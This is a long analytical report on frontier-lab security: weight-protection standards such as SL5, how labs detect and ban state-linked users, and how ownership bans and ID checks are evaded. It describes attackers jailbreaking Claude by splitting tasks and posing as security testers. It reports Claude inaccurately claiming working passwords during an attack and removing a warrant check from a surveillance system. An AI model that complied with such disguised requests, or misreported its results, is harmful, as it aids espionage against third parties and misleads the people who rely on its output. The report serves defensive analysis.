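On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run. ABC News reported this the same day in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed principles for a law on frontier AI. According to the passage about the delay, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), it would last six weeks or more, from November to January. Amodei's two main reasons are to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and to improve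 the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. He says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision.

Improving security before training starts makes sense because weights exist from the first hours of a run, and a nearly finished, unreleased model is the most valuable thing a thief could take. Six weeks is enough time to remove unnecessary permissions and to install and test limits, but not to build a data centre or replace the hardware in one, so the delay is unlikely to have brought Anthropic near SL5.

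Readers of the post disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up by delaying. One suspected that Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover would be so egregious that an employee would report it. Amodei has not published a list of what Anthropic changed, so for now his word is the only evidence that its security improved.

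### The dispute over SL5

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" because some of the equipment it required did not exist. RAND had deliberately left out measures that needed new science. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

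The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, takes an optimistic view. Lisa Thiergart, who leads it with Phil Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, described it in a May 2025 talk as a group of about 40 people from across the industry. Its aim was to give US labs the option of deploying SL5 within three years (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). The group has since grown to more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs, national-security leaders and chip suppliers (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*).

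The first draft of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and aims for protection against nation states by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a lab has to start on those years ahead. Weights would stay inside protected enclaves, each within a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Larger transfers would have to be carried on encrypted drives. Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data. The buildings would follow parts of the rules for rooms where US officials handle classified intelligence.

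The project calls its goal "optionality". A lab would prepare the slow parts now, and the SL5 Task Force says it could then switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is a clever way to postpone the cost, since a lab might never need to pay all of it. But the draft leaves large questions open: whether AI chips that meet the hardware requirements will be available in time, and how a lab could train one model across several sites if it had to carry large transfers between them by hand.

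Sceptics with experience of classified systems doubt that labs would ever secure their weights against states. In online debates about Anthropic's policy and RAND's levels, one of them argued that commercial companies would refuse the isolation and the restrictions on suppliers, install something weaker and call it equivalent. Another participant thought that confining weights to servers hardened against states would stop frontier training at Anthropic for months, if not years. Both are informal judgements, made without showing any calculations. The second does not contradict the Task Force's estimate of six months, which counts only from the decision to switch, after years of preparation.

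Nobody has published a good estimate of how much SL5 would slow down research once it was running, though the individual restrictions that would slow it are easier to identify. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people authorized to access the weights to the low tens, while others thought that impossible or unjustified. At SL5, a supervisor accompanies everyone who enters the protected area, and an engineer fixing an urgent fault cannot plug in a laptop to diagnose it. RAND thinks better software could ease the trade-off between security and research speed by letting many researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

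A lab that accepts these burdens when its rivals don't may fall behind them. Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If SL5 slowed a lab by a hypothetical 20 percent, the lab would lose more than ten weeks a year. Competitive companies are unlikely to accept such a delay unless their rivals have to do the same.

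This is one reason to think a company can't reach SL5 without the state. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who was also the lead author on RAND's report, proposes a national effort to get there. RAND had already judged that labs would probably need help from the national-security community. A government can require every lab to meet the same standard. It can also investigate the backgrounds of staff in ways that no employer may and, through the NSA, share what it knows about foreign hackers' unpublished methods.

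Government help does not guarantee security, and a government that helps protect a lab also learns how its defences work. RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches includes several US intelligence agencies. RAND also warns that labs will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

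Some people in these debates favour a compromise in which a lab isolates its research models and accepts that a determined state might steal the ones it sells to the public. RAND's SL5 similarly allows weights in production use to leave the isolated network. But this protects a model only until its release, and a restricted version may offer no extra safety after that. According to rud.is, Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The two differ in the filters around the model, and a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have the model without those filters.

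## State-linked users: how labs find and ban them

A state-linked user is an account holder who a lab believes is working for a government and who uses the lab's model for spying, hacking or propaganda. These users can sign up for the model, so they don't need to steal it. Their victims are people outside the lab, such as officials whose mailboxes they copy or exiles they track. Distillation is a separate problem, although the same team may investigate both.

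Labs get an unusually close view of this kind of spying because users have to describe their work to get a model's help with it. Their prompts may include target lists, code and progress reports for their superiors.

### From first signal to ban

Many investigations start with classifiers, programs that scan conversations for signs of prohibited use. Investigators then examine the account, including its language, its payment details and where its traffic comes from. In October 2026 OpenAI closed accounts used by Russian and Iranian propagandists. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russians wrote mostly in Russian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not serve Russia. Plenty of harmless people do the same, but the Russians also had ChatGPT write reports on their work for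 their superiors, which was more revealing. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that they wanted a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught".

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that Iranian propagandists registered with the company through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but then repeatedly told the model where they worked.

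Some leads come from outside the lab. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, gave Anthropic a tip that led to a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic. OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who kept returning to OpenAI's platform after a ban, and Anthropic then found a political campaign in Kenya on its own.

An operation seldom uses just one account, so investigators look for accounts that belong together. Anthropic tied 16 accounts to two Iranian surveillance units, and found one man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29. Linked accounts may share a server, a file or a set of instructions copied word for word. Two Chinese operations used the same commercial VPN exit, which is a reason to look further but weak evidence of a link, because the VPN company's other customers use that exit too. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation in another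 case, where about 70 supposedly independent news sites ran from a single deployment and some had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

A lab can ban a user without first identifying them, because breaking the lab's rules is enough. Anthropic, for example, banned an account that was drafting a specification for a Chinese anti-torpedo system, although it admitted that it could not attribute the work to a specific person or organisation.

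A lab also has to decide when to close accounts. Closing the first one it finds warns the operator before the lab has found the others, but waiting lets the hacking continue. In its best-known investigation, in 2025, Anthropic took ten days to map the operation and closed accounts as it identified them.

It also notified the affected organisations "as appropriate". Once warned, hacked companies can change their passwords and look for intruders. Warning individuals is harder, because a lab may not know how to reach a Uyghur in Syria whom a recruiter has been profiling, and a message to a monitored phone could put that person in more danger. In its surveillance cases, Anthropic says it shared identifiers with other companies and authorities, but doesn't mention contacting the people under surveillance.

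Finally, the lab adjusts its classifiers, shares its findings and may publish the case. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are not typical, and that it chose them because they were notable and novel. Such reports are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how many spies use AI, or which country has the most.

A model's own refusals can stop some misuse before the lab bans the user, but users can get around them. Claude, Anthropic's model, refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but did worse when he split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. It also refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese user whom Anthropic links to a police academy, but the user reworded the request and got a document naming ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

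### Five groups in 2024

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first well-known disclosure of state-linked users in February 2024. They said five state-affiliated groups had used OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly asked for translations, help with code, background research and text for phishing emails. OpenAI closed their accounts and said its models had given them only limited help beyond what ordinary tools offered.

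Microsoft had tracked these groups for years through their attacks on its customers. Western governments had publicly tied the Russian group, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, to Russian military intelligence. Readers could therefore check who Forest Blizzard was, but they had to trust the companies' claim that the accounts belonged to it.

### GTG-1002

The most disputed case is an operation that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which it detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed on November 13. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins but did not name the victims.

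The operators built a system that split each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from examining a network to breaking into it. In a shorter account of the case, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

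Anthropic says the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, a figure it derived from request volumes, tempo and patterns of activity. It is unclear exactly what this measures. In one of the full report's two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. If the low ends of these ranges go together, and the high ends do too, people contributed about three to five percent of the working time, well below the 10 to 20 percent of effort that Anthropic assigns to them. The percentage also leaves out the building of the system, which Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop at the time had taken people a lot of work.

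Claude was also unreliable at hacking. It reported finding passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its output.

#### What critics found missing

The report contained no indicators of compromise, which security firms routinely publish. These are traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who complained about the omission. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get a model to do so much of what they asked when it often refuses or misunderstands other users' requests.

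Anthropic also gave no grounds for calling the group Chinese or state-sponsored. The full report states both as fact. The shorter account says the company has "high confidence" in both, and by September 2026 Anthropic was calling the same episode a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The change in wording may only reflect house style, but readers cannot tell because Anthropic has never published its evidence.

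The day after publication, Anthropic corrected an error that had made the attack sound far faster than it was. It changed "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". As for the missing indicators, Anthropic had said from the start that it shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but that doesn't help anyone else who wants to check the story. Its September 2026 report includes lists of indicators for many of the cases, which partly answers the critics, though too late for GTG-1002.

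The lack of indicators is weak evidence that the operation was exaggerated. According to Anthropic, the hackers relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available tools, and traces of those would not identify anyone, though the addresses of their servers might have. Tentler's objection also looks weaker now. Anthropic's later cases include several users who got what they wanted by splitting up a task or inventing an innocent reason for it, so a patient team could plausibly have done the same in 2025.

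The attribution has held up less well. In November 2025 Anthropic described the group as well resourced and compared the scale of the operation to that of national campaigns, but predicted that groups with less money and skill would soon manage the same. Ten months later it wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". If Anthropic's high confidence was partly based on scale, that evidence is now weak. Anthropic may have had better evidence, such as servers that a known Chinese group had used before, but it has not published it.

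### The disclosures of 2026

Anthropic's September report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its best-supported espionage case involves a Russian-speaking actor who targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. The actor copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took a database with more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. AI agents checked whether security products had started to recognise the actor's malware, and rebuilt it if so.

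Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had separately described one of the actor's methods, which involved hotel wireless networks, in July 2026. So at least one other company had seen part of the operation, while readers have no similar outside evidence for GTG-1002.

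A second hacking case is harder to link to a state. Anthropic describes a "sustained espionage operation" against roughly 50 organisations, run by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group collected foreign military documents of the kind a government would want. But Anthropic also says their hands-on break-ins targeted only victims inside China. Students building a portfolio or hoping to sell software flaws might behave in much the same way.

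The surveillance cases have received less attention than the hacking cases, though they may matter more to the people targeted. One Chinese state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and asked for the assembly point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Another user, who spoke no Arabic, used the model to guide him through a multi-day attempt to recruit informants in Syria. He looked for people with money troubles or relatives in Xinjiang.

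Google sees some operations from both sides because it runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a North Korean group, APT45, that had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. APT27, which Google links to China, had used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relay machines that hide an attack's origin. Google says it disables malicious accounts. It also saw propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia use AI, but had not found the resulting material in circulation and saw no breakthrough in their methods.

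In OpenAI's October case, such material reached an audience. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did honest work without knowing who employed them. The Russians also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one of the events, and a Polish report about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. NPR reports that this was the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI had found.

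The Iranians used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The articles did better than the Iranians' social media comments, which hardly anyone seems to have read. OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, the first it had rated that high (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

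The operators' own accounts of their success deserve suspicion. OpenAI found that the Russian operators had taken credit for events they did not cause. Operators reporting to their bosses have a reason to exaggerate, and a lab that relies on those reports may repeat the exaggeration.

### How good is the evidence of a state link?

The labs support their attributions very unevenly. The table compares some of the main cases.

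| Operation | Who the lab thinks was responsible | Main evidence it published |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | A Chinese state-sponsored group, "high confidence" | None |
| Hacking in Ukraine and Europe | An actor consistent with Midnight Blizzard | Language, targets, methods, an operator's alias, technical indicators |
| Two Iranian surveillance units | Paramilitary and domestic security bodies, "high confidence" | Requests from senior officials, a shared state case-file system |
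| Recruiting informants in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security, "low confidence" | Chinese language, matching priorities, bids for government contracts |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates, "high confidence" | A planning file naming senior officials as recipients |
| Fake research centre in Latin America | People in Russia, perhaps tied to the organisation Politology | Language, apparent location, internal reports |
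| Fake journalists writing about Iran | An unidentified actor in Iran, apparently commercial | Language, apparent location, style of work |

Much of this evidence comes from what users typed, and it is only partly reliable. People have little reason to invent a dull government job when talking to a chatbot, and the Iranian propagandists' descriptions of their institutions matched document footers and public information about the people involved. But users do lie to models, as the GTG-1002 operators did when they claimed to work for a security firm. A user who tells Claude to act as an analyst "serving the government" of China might be an official, a contractor hoping to become one, or a novelist. The Emirati planning file has a similar weakness, because a consultant who wanted the government's business could have put the same names on it. Anthropic says it traced the operation to officials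 with high confidence, but it could not confirm that the files on the campaign's targets reached their intended recipients.

Anthropic linked its user in the Central African Republic to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's propaganda business. OpenAI separately saw signs of Politology in Latin America but did not make a firm attribution. The findings support each other to some extent because the labs examined different accounts, but both labs may have started from the same published research on Wagner.

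OpenAI said that the fake journalists looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, and that it could not identify the firm. Johnson's headline nevertheless attributes the AI journalists to "Iran". The customer may have been a state, a political party or a rich individual. Similarly, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes "a cluster originating in Russia", which gives a location without attributing the activity to the Russian state. The accounts in that case promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel.

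Labs themselves sometimes blur the attribution. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, ties the operations to the People's Republic of China in its title, but its text refers to accounts "likely originating from China". OpenAI also has an interest in the subject, because it needs many data centres and one group of accounts had spread the claim that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI described the wider debate as legitimate, and the accounts could well have been part of a covert operation. But a company that reports foreign support for an argument against its own building plans should make clear how much that support amounted to.

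Work reports are probably the most useful evidence of organisation in OpenAI's cases. The propagandists in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had asked ChatGPT to write and polish such reports, as the Russians did later. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who wanted to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help plan that campaign, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Such a report suggests that somebody assigned the work and expects updates, but it does not by itself show that a government did so.

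### What a ban achieves

A banned user loses the account and anything stored in it, and must find another way to get access. This can be a nuisance for a state employee with a daily quota of briefings, but it rarely stops an organisation's work.

Some banned users return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes the return of Storm-2035, an Iranian influence operation whose accounts the company had closed in August 2024. The October 2025 edition describes a likely Russian operation that had also returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Google reports that hackers have automated the process with software that registers accounts in bulk, exploits free trials and switches to another account when one stops working. Labs also try to block whole countries and the companies they own, but users get around those rules too.

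Some state-linked users spread their work across models from several labs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described an apparent Chinese surveillance operation that used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and another US lab. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) described a Chinese propagandist who worked with more than one model. A ban by one lab removes only one of these users' tools. Labs can close part of that gap by telling each other whom they have banned, as the tip from OpenAI that led Anthropic to Kenya shows.

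A ban also has no effect on models that users run themselves. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks. At his request, Claude removed the step that asked for a warrant before the system wrote a file about a phone's owner. Anthropic banned him, but by then the platform was running on local models, and the company concedes that the ban stopped only his design work and did not affect the finished product. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build targeting software with default targets in Taiwan already had a self-hosted model connected to it. Weapons engineers in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

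How much a ban hurts therefore depends on what the user is doing. Someone who translates news articles or writes abusive comments can switch to a free model and hardly notice the difference. Someone searching for unknown flaws in well-defended software may lose much more, and will be willing to spend more to get back in. Anthropic found that its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class, were used in only one of the September cases, which concerned copying the model. This suggests that access limits and safeguards on these models can help, though it might also mean that Anthropic missed some cases.

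A lab can sometimes close an influence operation while its operators are still drafting the plan, before a social network has anything to remove. Anthropic caught the 70 false news sites, which it traced to a French advertising agency, before they had built a real audience. But they had already published at least 8,913 articles, most of which had drawn little response, so the ban may not have prevented much. The earliest article by the invented journalists in OpenAI's case dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, the month of the ban. Closing an account also does not remove what its owner has already published. One of the invented journalists had posted in the open community section of Daily Kos, a US political site, and those posts were still online when NPR reported on the case.

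A ban also stops investigators from seeing what the user is doing. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep watching. But a lab that kept the account open to watch it would either be knowingly helping the user or have to secretly give them worse answers, and it would later owe the victims an explanation.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

Labs have published far more about the spies they caught than about users they banned by mistake. No lab appears to have released an error rate for its state-linked bans. The detection methods give some idea of which users are most likely to be wrongly banned.

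The labs block access from Iran, so ordinary Iranians and the Iranian security services both have to use a VPN to reach Claude or ChatGPT. A dissident in Tehran who translates police statements, collects the names of officials and asks about surveillance software may look a lot like a government analyst doing the same. An exile who studies propaganda may also look suspicious, because the work involves pasting it into the chat. Investigators who read the whole conversation should usually be able to tell the difference, but a classifier may close the account before anyone reads it.

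An appeal does little for dissidents banned on suspicion of spying. To show that they are dissidents, they have to explain where they are, and using the service from there already breaks the lab's rules, so the lab can drop the suspicion and still keep the ban.

The GTG-1002 operators claimed to be testing defences, the same explanation honest security researchers give. If a lab stops believing that explanation, it shuts out people who find flaws so that others can fix them. If it asks for proof of employment, large firms can provide it but independent researchers often can't.

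Ordinary customers can get into trouble when hackers steal their access keys. In several of Anthropic's cases, hackers ran their attacks with keys stolen from companies that used Claude. A French-speaking activist did this for a month, mixing his traffic with that of the keys' owners. Such an attack at first seems to the lab to come from the company paying the bill.

Bans can also reach a suspect's associates. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing a swarm of attack drones. The group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. In these weapons cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor. Banning a whole team that builds weapons is reasonable, because the work can easily move to a colleague's account. Applying the same rule to a university department or a shared office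 would punish people merely for working near a suspect.

The most serious mistakes would come after the ban, when a lab passes a name to a government or publishes details. Anthropic did not name the two students in Changsha, but it disclosed their province and field of study, where one had interned and which company was interviewing that student. Classmates could probably identify that student. Someone wrongly accused of espionage by a foreign company cannot easily answer the accusation, and reopening the account would not undo it.

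## Bans by country and ownership, and how they are evaded

The two students in Changsha whose accounts Anthropic closed had probably broken its rules just by having them, because Anthropic does not serve anyone in China. A lab needs evidence of misuse to ban an individual operator, but it can ban a whole class of customers based only on where they are or who owns them, without identifying who is behind each account. Such a ban covers spies whose prompts look harmless, but also every student, hospital and game studio in the same country.

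### The rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI never offered its models in mainland China, but many developers there used them anyway. In June 2024 it warned that it would block traffic from unsupported countries to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The block began on July 9 and was based on location, so a Chinese company with an office in Singapore could keep using the API.

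Anthropic closed that gap for its own models in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region Anthropic does not serve, wherever those organisations operate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, no other major US AI company had such a rule. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* make its policy on supported regions part of the contract with business customers.

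In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies working abroad. The rule was a year old, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out after finding that the May and November lists of supported countries were identical. By Meduza's summary, Anthropic excludes:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region
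- companies registered there, and their employees even when they are somewhere else
- companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly

OpenAI and Google do not exclude customers for having Chinese owners. In July 2026 both confirmed to the Financial Times that they had sold AI access to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military (Constantin, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2026). According to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), the sales are legal because US export controls apply to particular entities and places, and Singapore is not restricted.

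OpenAI said it allows Chinese-owned customers in places where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation, and that it considers more than a company's origin. Google said its terms in Singapore and Hong Kong forbid distillation, and that restrictions based on geography alone are easy to evade. Both statements appear in InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the newspaper's investigation.

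### A Singapore subsidiary

Straits Data, a hypothetical company, has an office and 80 staff in Singapore, but a group headquartered in Hangzhou owns all of it. The company passes Anthropic's location and registration tests because Anthropic serves Singapore, but it fails the ownership test because the Hangzhou group owns more than 50 percent. OpenAI and Google could still accept it as a customer.

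Now suppose the Hangzhou group owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 percent of Straits Data. Multiplying the stakes gives the group 36 percent of Straits Data, which is below the threshold. But the group can outvote everyone else in the holding company, which can outvote everyone else in Straits Data, so the group still chooses the management. Anthropic's 2025 announcement excludes any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, and gives majority ownership as one example. Straits Data is therefore almost certainly excluded, although the announcement gives no formula for indirect stakes. The US Treasury follows the chain of majority stakes, without multiplying them, when it applies its 50 percent rule for sanctions.

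Other structures are harder to judge. A Chinese group with 45 percent may control a company if the other shares are split among many small holders, but the share register alone would not prove it. If the Hangzhou group moved its headquarters to Singapore, the 50 percent clause would no longer cover its subsidiaries. The current rule on controlling stakes also covers people from unsupported regions, so Anthropic might have to decide whether a founder who emigrated ten years ago still counts as being from one.

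Under the employment rule, an engineer sent to Singapore by her employer in Hangzhou may not use Claude there, but a Chinese citizen who works for a French bank in Singapore may, because the rules do not mention nationality.

### Resellers, routers and clouds

Customers often reach a model through another company, so a lab may not know whom it is serving. The table, based on an analysis by CNAS, shows how this happens.

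| Intermediary | What it can see of the end customer | What the lab can see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform, such as Amazon's | Account, payment, network address, prompts and pattern of use | Possibly nothing |
| Commercial routing service | Account and network address | Prompts, under the router's name, and only the share sent to that lab |
| Routing software that customers run themselves | The customer is the operator, so nobody stands in between | Prompts, and whatever account the customer uses |
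| Transfer station | Everything if it forwards the requests, little if it only sells logins | Prompts, under a false or borrowed identity |

When a company uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, its requests go to Amazon, not Anthropic. Amazon promises not to share customers' prompts or the model's answers with the model's maker. Banks and hospitals want that promise, but it may prevent Anthropic from noticing that a barred company is using Claude. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to customers who come through cloud providers, and so does its 2025 ownership rule, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. But Anthropic may have to rely on the cloud provider to enforce both.

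The cloud provider has the information it would need for this but less reason to look, since it earns money whichever model a customer picks, and the big US platforms also host models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. CNAS adds that contracts between labs and cloud companies can leave it unclear who is responsible.

Routing services are mostly legitimate. They let software developers reach several labs' models through a single connection and switch models when one fails or gets expensive. But the router may present its own credentials to the lab, so a customer in Shenzhen looks to the lab like any other customer of the router.

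OpenAI has started to regulate these services. Since November 20, 2026, any company that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models has needed its approval first, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Apps that only use a model for their own features are exempt. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary, approved services must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate possible violations, and refuse users whom OpenAI or another service has banned. Its main example is b.ai, a reseller with more than two million users that lets them log in and pay anonymously. Because b.ai does not know who its customers are, it cannot keep banned users out, so it would have to change its business or give up OpenAI's models.

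Transfer stations, the unofficial resellers that serve barred users, are unlikely to apply for approval. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI describes them as a grey market for getting around both Chinese and American controls. Their customers include ordinary programmers and researchers as well as companies that copy models.

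Nobody has measured the whole market, but CNAS found that the leading reseller of access to Claude had completed more than 50,000 transactions. In one ordinary Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relays a report that the trade has grown rapidly despite the block.

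Some stations charge only 5 to 30 percent of the official price, according to Huxiu, but customers may get a worse or different model. In an audit Huxiu cites, the stations' versions scored up to 47 percent lower than OpenAI's own service, and about 46 percent of tests failed to confirm that the model was the one advertised. CNAS also warns that prompts reach Chinese state-linked telecom carriers, because some stations route traffic over those carriers' networks. If the connection is encrypted, the carrier sees only that data has passed, but the station's operator may still be able to read the prompts.

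The evidence in CNAS's paper suggests that OpenAI could not easily wipe out the trade, although Huxiu argues that it could, and that it tolerates resellers because they reach customers OpenAI cannot. Operators replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update a blocklist, and one large station lists a "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses. Lawsuits are slow and the operators are scattered. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, and the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Putting a station on the Commerce Department's export blacklist might not help much either, because the department does not currently treat API access to a model as subject to its controls.

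### Checking passports

If a lab cannot trust a customer's internet address or payment card, it can ask for a passport. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring such a check of organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through its API.

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it cut off Americans as well. The government lifted the order on June 30, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

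Since July 8, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask users of its consumer plans for government identification and biometric data. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested that Anthropic wanted the checks so it could bring the two models back, but Fable 5 returned a week before the policy took effect. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users must show an original photo ID to a camera and may have to take a live selfie. A company called Persona runs the checks, and Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is.

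Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that users complained in October that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified themselves with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, which Anthropic serves. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some holders of Chinese passports said they had lost access, while others said they had kept it. That difference is hard to explain by a simple ban on nationality. Anthropic may be combining the passport with other signs, such as an earlier login from China, but the users cannot tell.

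A passport is a poor test of Anthropic's rules because it shows citizenship, while the rules depend on where a person is, who employs them and who owns the employer. The checks in the July policy also do not apply to business subscriptions, although the ownership rule is aimed at businesses. And a check shows only who was in front of the camera, so someone else could use the account afterwards.

Sellers in China have apparently responded to the checks by advertising accounts registered to Indonesians. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports these advertisements and a viral post by a man who claimed to have paid villagers to pass the check. Nobody has confirmed his story, and the sellers do not promise that the accounts will survive. The checks have probably made resold accounts more expensive and less reliable, but Anthropic has not published how many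 barred users they have stopped.

Everyone who takes the check risks their privacy, though nearly all of them are allowed to use the service. They give a third company a copy of their passport and an image of their face, and they cannot change their face if someone steals the image. People who try to cheat take a bigger risk, since the websites that offer forged documents may keep the photographs their customers upload.

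### Are class bans worth it?

Anthropic's main argument for its rule is that China can compel companies to share data or help its intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. A subsidiary with no record of misuse could receive such an order through its parent, and the lab could not predict this from its logs, which is a good reason to act before misuse occurs. The argument is weaker support for limiting the rule to majority-owned companies, because Beijing can also put pressure on a company in which Chinese investors own a fifth if the founder's family lives in China.

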